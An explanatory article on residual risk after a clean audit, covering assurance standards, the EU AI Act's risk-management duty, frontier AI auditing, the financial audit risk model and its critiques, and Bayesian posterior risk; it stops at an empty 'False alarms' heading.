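# Residual risk after an audit: why uncertainty remains when an audit passes

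## What an audit promises, and two meanings of residual risk

In an audit, someone other than the party responsible for a set of claims tests them against fixed criteria and reports a conclusion. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. The directors publish figures for profit, assets and debts, and an outside accounting firm examines the underlying records and gives an opinion on whether the figures follow the accounting rules. Auditors also examine greenhouse gas statements, hiring procedures, computer systems and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

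When an auditor finds nothing wrong, readers have reason to think a serious error is less likely than before, but they don't have proof that there is none. The remaining doubt can be called "residual risk". Risk managers use the same term for the danger that a hazard still poses after every safeguard is in place. Confusing the two meanings makes it easy to mistake a passed audit for a finding that something is safe.

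### The parts of an audit

The purpose of an audit is to raise the confidence readers can place in the accounts, according to the External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 200* (2026). This is New Zealand's edition of ISA 200, the international standard on what an auditor of accounts must achieve, and it covers accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. A companion standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), covers claims about anything other than past finances. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes both international standards. It reserves the word "audit" for accounts and calls the wider activity an "assurance engagement", though most other people call both of them audits.

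Every such engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, as a company's directors do for its finances or a factory's owner does for its emissions. The auditor gathers evidence and forms a conclusion. The intended users, such as investors, lenders or regulators, make decisions that depend on the claims. Under the IAASB framework, the auditor cannot also be the responsible party or an intended user. The responsible party may, however, hire the auditor.

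An auditor tests a claim about the world, and the framework distinguishes the claim from what it describes. If a factory's owner states that the factory emitted 40,000 tonnes last year, the emissions are the subject matter and the statement is the information about it. Many claims are implicit. The IAASB's *Glossary of Terms* (2009) defines assertions as representations by management, "explicit or otherwise", so when management values stock at £3 million in the accounts, it also asserts that the goods exist and belong to the company.

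To test a claim, the auditor needs criteria, the benchmarks for measuring or judging the subject. For accounts, these are the accounting rules. Elsewhere they may be a law, a contract or a code of conduct that the company wrote for itself. The same subject can do well on one measure and poorly on another. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Criteria must therefore be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, which rules out vague expectations, and users must be able to see them.

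Auditors gather evidence by inspecting documents, watching procedures being carried out, asking outsiders such as banks to confirm a figure, redoing calculations and questioning staff. They judge the evidence by its quantity and quality, and gathering more of it may not make up for poor quality.

An audit ends with an opinion, in which the auditor vouches for the claims being audited. This separates an audit from a report of test results. In what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement, a client and an accountant agree on a list of checks, the accountant reports and vouches for only the results, and the recipients draw their own conclusions.

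### Material misstatement and the two levels of assurance

A misstatement is a difference between what the responsible party reported and what the criteria require. It can be deliberate or accidental, and it can be an omission. Auditors are concerned with material misstatements, which could reasonably be expected, alone or together, to change users' decisions. Whether a misstatement is material depends on its nature as well as its size. A £50,000 error in a large retailer's turnover would probably not change users' decisions, but a hidden £50,000 payment to a government inspector might. ISA 200 does not require auditors to find misstatements that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole, so even a perfect audit can leave small errors behind.

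Materiality depends on who the users are and what they need to know. The IAASB tells auditors to consider users as a group and, ordinarily, to set aside the special needs of particular ones. An error can therefore be immaterial in the auditor's sense and still seriously harm a user with unusual needs.

An auditor who finds no material misstatement gives an "unmodified" conclusion, commonly called a clean opinion or a pass. The alternatives are a qualified opinion (the claims hold "except for" some matter), an adverse opinion (the claims do not hold) and a disclaimer (the auditor lacked the evidence to form an opinion).

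A clean opinion gives either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor words it positively: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." Limited assurance is weaker, and the auditor words it negatively, writing that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a breach. It also requires less work. The auditor may examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff, test few or none of the company's internal checks, and compare quarterly totals where a fuller audit would use monthly ones. The threshold for a material error is the same at both levels because users need the same information either way, but the chance that the auditor has missed such an error is higher with limited assurance.

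Neither level comes with a number. The IAASB accepts that the level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", and it lets limited assurance range from just better than trivial to just short of reasonable. The auditor in a limited engagement must therefore summarise the procedures, so that readers can judge how far to rely on the conclusion. Two auditors can both give reasonable assurance with quite different chances of error, and readers couldn't tell from the standard wording which opinion was less likely to be wrong.

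### Why auditors promise only reasonable assurance

Under ISA 200, an auditor "is not expected to, and cannot, reduce audit risk to zero". Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain a material misstatement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies in the United States, uses almost the same definition in *AS 1101* (2010). That standard requires auditors to reduce the risk to an "appropriately low level" but, like ISA 200, gives no figure.

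The definition leaves out the opposite mistake, in which an auditor condemns sound accounts. The External Reporting Board calls that risk "ordinarily insignificant" but gives no reason. A likely reason is that a company facing an undeserved bad opinion will hurry to produce the missing evidence before the auditor signs, while nobody at the company has the same motive to correct an undeserved good one.

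*International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200) attributes the limit on an audit's assurance to three "inherent limitations". The edition that the International Federation of Accountants published for accounting periods from December 2009 already contained them in nearly the same words.

The accounts depend on judgement. A company must estimate how many of its customers will pay their bills, or how long a machine will last, and several answers may be acceptable. An auditor can rule out an absurd estimate or spot a pattern of estimates that all raise the reported profit. But further checking cannot turn an estimate into a fact, because the customers have not yet paid or defaulted.

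Auditors are also limited in what evidence they can get. Managers may fail to provide information, on purpose or by oversight, so the auditor cannot be certain that the files are complete. People who commit fraud may forge documents and agree on a story. Auditors are not trained to authenticate documents, and they are allowed to accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. They also lack an investigator's legal powers, such as the power to search.

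The remaining limits on an audit are time and money. Accounts become less useful as they age, so users want an opinion within months, and they want it at a tolerable price. Auditors therefore put most of their effort where they expect errors and test only some transactions. An error in an area nobody considered risky has a good chance of going undetected.

A bigger budget would ease only some of these limits. It would pay for a larger sample and might pay for somewhat better evidence, but it would not reduce the uncertainty in an estimate made in good faith. The limits also affect some subjects more than others. The External Reporting Board singles out fraud (especially by senior managers or by several people together), dealings with related parties, breaches of law, and future events that may put a company out of business. Several of these are matters users most want an auditor to settle.

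A sceptic could argue that auditors have an interest in promising little, because if they guaranteed correct accounts they would have to pay for every wrong set. ISA 200 offers some protection against auditors using modest promises to excuse poor work. Under the standard, difficulty, time and cost are not in themselves valid reasons to skip a procedure that has no alternative, and the inherent limitations of an audit do not excuse settling for unpersuasive evidence. But auditors are also expected to form an opinion at reasonable cost, so they must use professional judgement to decide when cost is a legitimate constraint and when it is an excuse.

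Much the same is true outside finance. The IAASB describes zero risk as "very rarely attainable or cost beneficial" and gives similar reasons: auditors test selectively, internal controls have their own weaknesses, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. There are exceptions, such as the floor area of a leased building, which an auditor can confirm by measuring it, but few claims that people pay to have audited are that simple.

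### Residual risk as the danger left after safeguards

In risk management, the analysis starts with a hazard, such as a machine that can crush a hand. Engineers add a guard and an emergency stop, and managers train the operators. The danger that remains, because guards break and people reach around them, is the residual risk. Someone has identified it, estimated it and accepted it.

The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, uses the phrase this way. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them. The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, requires measures such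 that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those they cannot eliminate, and then inform the organisations that will use the system and, where appropriate, train them.

Article 9 doesn't set a figure for how much risk is acceptable or specify who decides. The provider presumably makes the first judgement, since it runs the process. Providers must also test their systems before sale against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, which gives an outsider something firmer to check than the word "acceptable". The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

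These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review notes that these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

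### Residual risk as the chance that a clean opinion is wrong

For an auditor, residual risk is the possibility that the audit passed by mistake because neither the company's own checks nor the auditor's procedures caught a material misstatement. Auditors have a formula that calculates this audit risk from the chance that a misstatement occurs and the chance that each set of checks misses it. The risk can't be traced to a specific error, because anyone who knew of one would have reported it.

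The two risks therefore call for different remedies. A better guard on the machine reduces the danger to hands but barely changes the auditor's chance of error. Checking a larger sample of inspection records reduces that chance, but it protects hands only if it reveals a fault that someone then repairs. The two risks are connected because managers rely on an estimate of the danger when they decide to accept it. If the estimate is wrong and the auditor has passed it, they have accepted a different danger from the one they face.

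Three invented cases show how the two meanings of residual risk differ. In each, a developer sells software that looks for tumours on chest X-rays, and an auditor gives the developer's claims a clean opinion.

Suppose first that the developer states that the software misses 8 in every 100 tumours. Hospitals know this and keep a radiologist as a second reader. The auditor runs the software on fresh images, finds a miss rate of about 8 in 100 and passes the claim. Some patients will still be harmed, so plenty of residual risk remains in the risk manager's sense. The auditor's opinion is nevertheless correct, but it does not mean that the software rarely misses a tumour.

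Suppose another developer makes the same claim and adds that it holds for every make of scanner the software supports. On one older make, the software misses 40 tumours in 100. The developer never tried that make, and the auditor's images included none from it. The claim is false, a hospital with the older scanner would have decided differently had it known, and the clean opinion is wrong. The developer's list of hazards looks the same as in the other case, but nobody accepted this danger, because it was unknown.

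The third developer's software misses 1 tumour in 1,000, exactly as claimed, and a hundred hospitals each use it on 500 patients with tumours in a year. That averages half a miss per hospital, but by chance alone about nine of the hundred will see two or more. A doctor at one of those nine may think the audit failed, even though the claim was true and the audit opinion was right. A couple of misses at one hospital cannot show whether the software has a hidden fault or the hospital had bad luck. Telling the two apart requires pooled results from many hospitals.

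A false claim may also happen to harm no one. In the second case, the hospitals might scrap their old scanners before anyone uses the software on them, and the auditor's mistake might then never be discovered. The number of accidents is therefore a poor measure of how many audit opinions are wrong.

It is also a poor way to judge auditors. The auditor in the second case may have chosen the images carelessly, or may have followed a sensible plan that happened to miss one make of scanner. Under ISA 200, the later discovery of a material misstatement in audited accounts "does not by itself indicate" that the auditor broke the standards. That depends on which procedures the auditor carried out, what evidence they produced and whether the report fitted that evidence. This rule is fair to auditors but less helpful to users, who relied on a false claim either way.

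### What an AI audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for the developers of the most capable AI systems. An outside party with deep access to non-public information would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit can support.

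Such an audit has several layers to examine. The first is the model, the trained program that turns an input into an output. The second is the system the company builds around the model, with filters that block dangerous requests, software tools the model can operate and rules about who gets access. The third is the company's practices, such as who can stop a release, how staff protect the model from thieves and what happens after an incident. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing a conclusion about the whole from a test of one layer. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a test offers little protection if a thief can copy it and remove the refusals, and a model can do harm inside the company that built it before any customer has used it.

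Auditors can examine more than financial statements. The IAASB framework also lists systems, processes and behaviour, and gives "the fitness for purpose of a software package" as one example. But an AI developer's claims about its safeguards differ from the claims in a balance sheet. A balance sheet describes a company's position on one past date, in money, under accounting rules that companies share, and an auditor can ask a bank to confirm the cash. An AI developer might claim that its safeguards stop users from getting help with a biological weapon. That is a claim about what will happen when users type prompts that nobody has typed before. It has no natural unit of measurement, and the developer may have set the criteria for judging it.

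Often there is no finished set of figures to check either, so the auditor has to run the tests and produce the measurements. The IAASB calls this a direct engagement and recognises an additional risk, that the auditor's own measurements are inaccurate. When auditors examine a process, their conclusion ordinarily covers the period they examined, and they give no view on whether it will keep working. But users of AI mostly want to know how a system will behave in the future. Brundage and colleagues think that changes to a model, to the software around it or to the way people use it can make an accurate conclusion misleading "within days or weeks".

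The two kinds of residual risk also relate differently in audits of accounts and audits of AI claims. A wrong opinion on a balance sheet does harm through the decisions of people who trusted the figures. A developer's safety claim is very often itself a statement of residual risk in the risk manager's sense, which is the danger left once the safeguards are on. An auditor who wrongly passes that claim has approved a wrong estimate of danger, and the danger can harm people who never read the audit.

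## The audit risk model in financial auditing

Financial auditors use the audit risk model, a formula for audit risk, mainly to plan their testing. They estimate how likely a material misstatement is to get past the company's own checks, then plan enough testing to bring audit risk down to a target.

### The three risks

Auditors apply the model to one assertion at a time, such as the claim that customers owe a company the £10 million shown in its books. The PCAOB defines three risks for each assertion.

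*Inherent risk* is how susceptible the assertion is to a material misstatement, leaving aside the company's controls. Controls are internal checks, such as a rule that a second person must approve every payment. An earlier PCAOB standard, *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, gives some examples. Cash is easier to steal than coal, people get complex calculations wrong more often than simple ones, and estimates are riskier than routine facts. Events outside the company can also raise inherent risk. For example, a new technology can make the company's products obsolete, leaving its inventory worth less than the books show.

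*Control risk* is the risk that the company's controls will neither prevent such a misstatement nor detect it in time. Some control risk always remains, because staff make mistakes or collude and managers can override the rules.

*Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a misstatement. It depends on how effective the procedures are and how carefully the auditor carries them out.

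Inherent and control risk exist whether or not anyone audits the company, so the auditor can only assess them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2110* (2010), that means studying the company's industry, accounting policies, executive pay (a bonus tied to profit is a reason to inflate profit) and control design. An auditor who tests a control and finds that it works may lower the estimate of control risk, but the test doesn't improve the control. The auditor can, however, reduce detection risk by seeking stronger evidence, testing closer to the year-end or examining more items.

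If AR stands for audit risk and the other letters for the three risks above, the model is:

AR = IR × CR × DR

### From the formula to the amount of testing

An auditor starts with a target for audit risk, estimates inherent and control risk, and solves for the detection risk that the target allows:

DR = AR ÷ (IR × CR)

*An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984) includes a case in which the auditor wants audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk and control risk at 50% each. Allowable detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 20%. In a hypothetical set of 100 such accounts, material errors arise in 50, and the companies' controls catch and correct 25 of these, which leaves 25 for the auditor to find. To leave no more than 5 undetected, the auditor can miss at most one in five.

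The auditor then turns the 20% into a number of items to check. Suppose customers owe £10 million in total, and an overstatement of £500,000 would be material. The auditor picks single pounds at random, looks up the invoice each one belongs to, and accepts the account only if every invoice is genuine. If £500,000 of the total is fictitious, each pick has a 95% chance of landing on a genuine pound, so the chance that *n* picks all miss the fictitious pounds is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 20% at 32 picks.

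The estimates of inherent and control risk greatly affect the workload. An auditor who assumes the worst, setting both at 100%, would have to get detection risk down to 5%, which takes 59 picks. The auditor can also divide detection risk between two kinds of procedure. Analytical procedures compare the figures with expected values, for instance this year's sales with last year's. If these procedures would miss half of all material errors, the detailed checks can miss 40% and still keep detection risk at 20% (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so 18 picks are enough.

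If the estimates of inherent and control risk are low enough, the formula requires no testing. For example, an inherent risk of 50% and a control risk of 10% multiply to 5%, which already meets a 5% target for audit risk. The PCAOB's earlier standard still required auditors to test any balance that could contain a material misstatement, however low their estimates.

### From SAP 54 to today's standards

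The model grew out of statistical sampling. *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008) traces it to a 1972 article by Elliott and Rogers. They treated an audit as a hypothesis test and concentrated on beta risk, which here is the risk of accepting accounts that contain a material error. They proposed that an auditor could tolerate a higher beta risk in sampling, and so use a smaller sample, where the company had good controls or where other audit procedures covered the same accounts.

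In the same year the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body that then wrote US auditing standards, put the idea into an appendix to its Statement on Auditing Procedure 54 (SAP 54). The formula there used reliability, the complement of risk:

S = 1 − (1 − R) ÷ (1 − C)

R is the overall reliability the auditor wants, C is the auditor's reliance on the company's controls, and S is the reliability required from the auditor's own tests. If R is 95% and C is 50%, S must be 90%. In terms of risk, 5% is the product of 50% and 10%, so the formula multiplied risks from the start.

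The formula had no term for inherent risk. Canadian auditors argued for one, and a 1980 study by the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants included it, but the AICPA at first did not. Its next version of the formula, in *Audit sampling* (1981), better known as SAS 39, multiplied the risks that internal control, analytical review and detailed tests would each miss a material error. According to a footnote, inherent risk was hard and possibly costly to quantify, so the model set it at one, the highest possible value. Experience suggested that inherent risk was much lower, so the AICPA expected the actual overall risk to usually be smaller than the formula showed.

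Two years later, the AICPA's *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (SAS 47, 1983) made inherent risk a separate factor and combined analytical review and detailed tests into detection risk. Auditors who thought inherent risk was too much trouble to assess could still set it at the maximum.

Leslie, an auditor at the Canadian firm Clarkson Gordon, thought adding inherent risk to the formula would lead auditors to test too little. In his example, controls miss 30% of material errors, analytical review misses 40% and detailed tests miss 25%, which gives an overall risk of 3% under SAS 39. If the auditor adds an inherent risk of 25%, the detailed tests become unnecessary, because 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.4 is already 3%. Even with an inherent risk of 75%, which means the company is more likely than not to have a material error, the sample shrinks by 21%. Leslie preferred a Bayesian formula,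 which updates the prior probability of error after a clean audit. In the 75% case, it would have required a sample 77% larger than under SAS 39.

Current American standards keep the relationship between the risks but don't express it as a formula. The PCAOB describes audit risk as "a function of" the risk of material misstatement and detection risk, and requires auditors to accept less detection risk as the risk of misstatement rises. Its current sampling standard, *AS 2315*, applies the same logic to sample sizes, also without a formula. SAS 47 had already allowed auditors to express the risks either as percentages or on a scale from minimum to maximum. Prinsloo records that by 1992 the AICPA was describing the formula in its sampling standard as "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors" that affect the separate risks. The European Union has since adopted the three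 categories of risk outside accounting, for audits of large online platforms under its Digital Services Act.

The retreat from numbers was partly a result of how the AICPA's standards board worked. In *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, Kinney (1984) wrote from his experience of the board that accounting firms with highly structured methods voted for structured standards, while firms with loose methods voted against them. He thought that a short, simple formula was unlikely to be technically correct and that the board would not support a complex one.

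### Objections to the model

Critics' main objection is that the three risks depend on one another. The chance that an error arises and controls miss it is the chance that it arises multiplied by the chance that controls miss it *given that it has arisen*. An auditor who uses the controls' average performance instead can badly misjudge the risk. Suppose inherent risk is 50% and controls in companies of this type miss 20% of errors on average. The product is 10%, so a target audit risk of 5% allows a detection risk of 50%. But careless managers may both cause errors and neglect controls. If controls miss 40% of errors in the companies where errors arise, the product is 20% and the actual audit risk is 10%, twice the target.

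Cushing and Loebbecke made this case in 1983, and Prinsloo explains how they extended it to detection risk. An auditor who compares this year's figures with last year's assumes that both sets came from sound records. If the company's controls are weak, that assumption may be false, which would make the comparison less reliable.

Kinney, then at the University of Michigan, illustrated the problem with the search for guns at Kansas City's airport. In the example, a security worker is asked how many passengers would carry a gun on board if there were no checks, and how many of those passengers the checks would catch. Passengers know about the X-ray machine and most leave their guns at home, so the number who bring one to the airport depends on the controls. The worker can't tell how much of the machine's effect comes from deterring passengers and how much from detecting guns.

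Defenders of the model reply that it never required the risks to be unrelated, only that the auditor assess each one in light of the others. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler give an example in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000). Two companies have identical controls, but one is inherently riskier. An auditor who looks only at the design of the controls will give both the same control risk. To use the model properly, the auditor should assign the riskier company a higher control risk, because its controls have more potential misstatements to catch. This answers the mathematical objection, but the three researchers themselves say that such assessments call for "subtle, highly skilled judgment".

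The airport example also shows that nobody observes inherent risk, because it is defined as the risk of error with no controls in place, and companies that publish accounts have controls. Kinney expected the security worker to answer, "How should I know?" He proposed skipping the separate estimates of inherent and control risk and judging directly how likely it is that a gun is on the plane or, for an auditor, that a material error has got past the controls. SAS 47 permitted this. In the worked example above, the auditor would estimate the combined figure of 25% directly and arrive at the same detection risk of 20%. An auditor also has better evidence for the combined figure, since errors found in earlier audits are errors that the controls failed to stop. When Shailer, Wade and colleagues asked senior auditors at large firms in Sydney, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland about inherent risk, a third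 said they assess it jointly with control risk.

Joint assessment also prevents auditors from counting inherent risk twice. SAS 39 had no separate place for inherent risk, and Kinney believed that many auditors working under it had implicitly allowed for that risk when they scored the controls. An auditor might have recorded 20% as "control risk" but meant the chance that an error would arise and get past the controls. Under SAS 47, the same auditor might multiply that 20% by an inherent risk of 50% and get 10%. Allowable detection risk for a 5% target would then rise from 25% to 50%, and the true audit risk would be 10%. Kinney did not know how common this mistake was and left the question to behavioural research. Auditors who set either risk at the maximum also avoid double counting, but they have to do more testing.

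Another criticism is that the model allows an account to contain only no net error or an error of exactly the material amount. Leslie thought that a model with a full range of errors might give substantially different answers. Kinney doubted it, because several follow-ups to an earlier model of his had allowed a continuous range and the results were not meaningfully different. He added that any difference might be small compared with the imprecision of auditors' judgements.

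For large errors, the simplification overstates the risk. The 32 picks in the worked example have a 19% chance of missing an overstatement of £500,000, but less than a 0.1% chance of missing one of £2 million. Small errors are a bigger problem because several in different accounts can add up to a material one.

The model has a general weakness in combining risks, because it deals with one assertion and the auditor's opinion covers the accounts as a whole. If an auditor accepted a 5% risk on each of 20 unrelated assertions, the chance of at least one undetected material error would be 64%. Under the PCAOB's earlier standard, auditors were to keep the risk on each account low enough to support an opinion on the whole, but the standard prescribed no method and noted only that auditors use "various approaches". Auditors ordinarily set a lower threshold for error in each account than for the accounts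 overall, which reduces the problem. Prinsloo argues that, because of this difficulty, the model should be used only for planning an audit, not for calculating the risk that remains at the end.

In 1989, Kinney gave another reason for the same caution. The formula covers only the case in which an error arises and every check misses it. In practice, a test sometimes indicates an error, but the auditor investigates and wrongly concludes that the accounts are correct. The formula is accurate only if every such warning leads to corrected accounts. Aldersley, who defended the model, replied that auditors who find a misstatement do get it corrected, so the omitted cases hardly matter. But he agreed that auditors who decide on further work in response to earlier results will almost certainly understate the risk unless they allow for this in the calculation.

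Finally, the auditor may misjudge the inputs. In Kinney's example, an auditor puts the chance that controls miss an error at 30% when the correct figure is 50%. If everything else is right, audit risk is then two-thirds higher than the auditor believes. Cushing and Loebbecke recommended estimating high to leave a margin. The PCAOB also requires auditors to revise their assessments if they find more misstatements in a sample than they expected. But an auditor who took a small sample because they were too optimistic will get no warning if they find no errors in it.

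Despite all this, Kinney thought the formula had done more good than harm. It had directed auditors to the relevant factors and shown whether each one should increase or decrease the amount of testing. He had heard of a firm that avoided the formula because the samples it required were too large, but never of a critic who rejected it in order to take larger ones.

### Whether auditors follow the model

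Few auditors seem to have used the model as a calculation. Prinsloo cites a 1976 survey in which only 29% of practitioners tried to quantify the risk of missing a material error, and the share had not risen by 1984. By the 1990s firms mostly rated risks as high, moderate or low. The scale can affect the assessment. Reimers, Wheeler and Dusenbury found in 1993 that auditors who gave control risk as a number put it significantly lower than auditors who described it in words.

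Experiments in the 1980s tested whether auditors' judgements agreed with the formula. Jiambalvo and Waller had auditors set the acceptable risk for detailed tests, either directly or after assessing each component. The two approaches gave similar answers, but these did not closely match the results of applying the formula to the auditors' own component estimates. In a study by Daniel, the auditors' component estimates implied an audit risk of 1%, while their intuitive figure was 5%. Daniel suspected that some had picked 5% because textbooks use it so often. Leslie had noticed the same habit and blamed an example in SAS 39 that readers had taken for a rule.

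These results do not show whether the auditors combined the risks badly or the formula combines them in a way that doesn't fit what auditors know. Libby, Artman and Willingham obtained a result more favourable to the model in 1985. The effect of auditors' control evaluations on their plans closely matched the model's predictions, but the study did not examine whether the model was right.

Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, tested how auditors handle dependence between risks. They gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases that varied four inherent risk factors and the results of control tests. Assessments of inherent and control risk rose and fell together. Critics can cite this correlation as evidence that the risks are not independent, but auditors' assessments should also be correlated if, as Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler argue, auditors must assess each risk in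 light of the other. The correlation does not show whether the auditors adjusted by the right amount.

Quadackers, Mock and Maijoor examined working papers, the files in which auditors record their plans and findings, for eight clients of four Dutch firms. Auditors' assessments of risk factors varied substantially from year to year, but their audit programmes varied less. A 1999 review by Bedard, Mock and Wright also found that the type of evidence auditors gathered was generally not statistically related to their risk assessments, and that information on the amount of evidence was limited.

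Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen (2008), in *Evidential Effort and Risk Assessment in Auditing*, found a closer link. They drew 78 audits from 1996 to 1999 at random from the files of one Big 4 office whose clients were mostly technology companies. For the revenue part of each audit, they recorded whether the auditors had rated inherent and control risk low, medium or high. They scored each planned procedure from 1 to 3 by how independent its evidence was of the client's management, so that a letter direct from a bank scored 3 and a document prepared by the client scored 1. They also measured the hours spent.

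Auditors planned to gather more independent evidence where inherent risk was higher, and spent more hours on testing where control risk was higher. They responded differently to the two ratings even though the ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.75. Multiplying the ratings into one score made the link with the type of evidence disappear. That counts against Kinney's proposal to assess the two risks jointly, since a single score may reflect the level of risk without indicating how to respond to it. The coefficients in the study's text differ from those in its tables. Both sets support the findings given here, but they disagree about whether control risk affects the timing of tests. All 78 audits also ended in clean opinions with no later restatement or known allegation of failure, so the data can't show whether the extra work was enough.

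Waller's 1993 study came closer to testing whether auditors' risk assessments are accurate. He analysed about 5,000 assessments from 215 KPMG Peat Marwick audits, along with whether the auditors had found a misstatement above their threshold. Unlike the later studies, his found no significant association between inherent and control risk, probably because auditors had mostly set control risk at the maximum to avoid testing controls. Higher inherent risk was weakly associated with more detected misstatements. This association was considerably stronger for the most important assertion in each account. Auditors typically gave the account's other assertions the same rating, so they seem to have assessed one assertion carefully and copied its rating to the rest. Because the study covers only misstatements that auditors found, it can't show how well their ratings predicted the ones they missed.

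## How likely a hidden fault is once the audit has passed

A reader of a clean audit opinion needs to know how likely it is that the accounts contain a material misstatement, given that they passed. Multiplying inherent, control and detection risk, even if each is estimated perfectly, instead gives the probability that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the audit misses it. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, calls this product a joint probability and the figure the reader needs a conditional probability, and argues that the conditional probability is the better measure of risk.

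Joint risk is the number of wrong passes as a share of all audits, including those in which the auditor found an error. Posterior risk is the number of wrong passes as a share of passes. An accounting firm can use joint risk to forecast how many wrong passes it will issue per hundred clients. An investor relying on one of the firm's passes needs posterior risk, which is at least as high as joint risk because there can't be more passes than audits.

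### Deriving posterior risk from Bayes' theorem

Let F stand for a material fault in the accounts and C for a clean result, and read P(F | C) as "the probability of F given C". By the definition of conditional probability:

P(F | C) = P(F and C) ÷ P(C)

The top of the fraction is the joint risk, which is the prior probability of a fault multiplied by the chance that every check misses it:

P(F and C) = P(F) × P(C | F)

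Clean results come from faulty accounts that slipped through and from sound accounts that passed, so the bottom of the fraction is:

P(C) = P(F) × P(C | F) + P(not F) × P(C | not F)

Putting the pieces together gives Bayes' theorem:

P(F | C) = P(F) × P(C | F) ÷ [P(F) × P(C | F) + P(not F) × P(C | not F)]

Leslie assumes that sound accounts always pass, which makes P(C | not F) equal to 1. If *p* is the prior probability of a fault and *b* is the chance that all the checks miss it, the formula shrinks to:

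Posterior risk = *pb* ÷ (*pb* + 1 − *p*)

The Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants (CICA) recommended this version in its 1980 study, taking it from a 1979 book by Leslie, Teitlebaum and Anderson. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) describes the two main approaches of the period as the multiplied formula in the United States and Britain and the Bayesian one in Canada.

In Leslie's earlier example, the three checks miss 30%, 40% and 25% of material errors, so *b* is 0.03. Take 10,000 accounts and a prior of 25%. Of the 2,500 faulty accounts, 75 get through. All 7,500 sound ones pass as well, so there are 7,575 passes, and 75 of them (0.99%) are wrong. With a prior of 75%, 225 faulty accounts get through but only 2,500 sound ones join them, and 8.26% of the passes are wrong. Leslie's figures for a wider range of priors are:

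| Prior probability of a fault | Joint risk | Posterior risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |
| 25% | 0.0075 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.0150 | 0.0291 |
| 75% | 0.0225 | 0.0826 |
| 90% | 0.0270 | 0.2126 |
| 95% | 0.0285 | 0.3631 |
| 99% | 0.0297 | 0.7481 |
| 100% | 0.0300 | 1.0000 |

When the prior is low, the columns for joint and posterior risk are nearly the same, so confusing them would do little harm. But joint risk can never exceed 3% here, however high the prior. As the prior rises from 75% to 95%, joint risk grows by about a quarter, while posterior risk more than quadruples.

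Joint risk and posterior risk can rank audits in opposite orders, which is what Johnstone means by saying that they have "no necessary correlation". Suppose one auditor faces a 90% prior probability of a fault and uses checks that miss 2% of faults. Joint risk is 1.8% and posterior risk is 15%. Another auditor faces a prior probability of 20% and uses checks that miss 15% of faults. Joint risk is higher, at 3%, but posterior risk is only 3.6%.

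Srivastava (2010), in *An Introduction to Evidential Reasoning for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, rewrites the formula in odds, which makes it easier to follow. The prior odds that the accounts are sound are multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the accounts are sound than if they are faulty. Leslie's three checks together have a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33. They raise prior odds of 3 to 1 in favour of soundness to 100 to 1, but raise prior odds of 1 to 19 to only about 1.75 to 1, which is the 36% risk of a fault shown in the table. To bring the risk down to 5%, an auditor needs final odds of 19 to 1.

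A pass cannot reassure someone who is already certain of a fault, because that person's odds of soundness are zero, and zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. If all 10,000 accounts are faulty, the 300 that pass are all misses.

It matters, though, what the person is certain of. Leslie's formula excludes accounts once the company's controls catch an error in them. Kinney points out that a fuller model would pass those accounts, now corrected, to the auditor for testing. With a prior of 25%, this lowers posterior risk only from 0.99% to 0.80%. Applied to a prior of 75%, the same change lowers it from 8.3% to 2.8%. Someone certain that an error arose at some point would be left with a risk of about 4%, because the company had a 70% chance of correcting it.

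Both versions are useful. Leslie expected the auditor to look into what the company's own checkers had found, so a clean result meant the checkers had found nothing either. An outside reader usually can't tell whether the company corrected a large error before the auditor arrived, so Kinney's version is more accurate for that reader. The high figures at the bottom of Leslie's table apply to people who have reason to think the finished accounts are wrong.

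### False alarms

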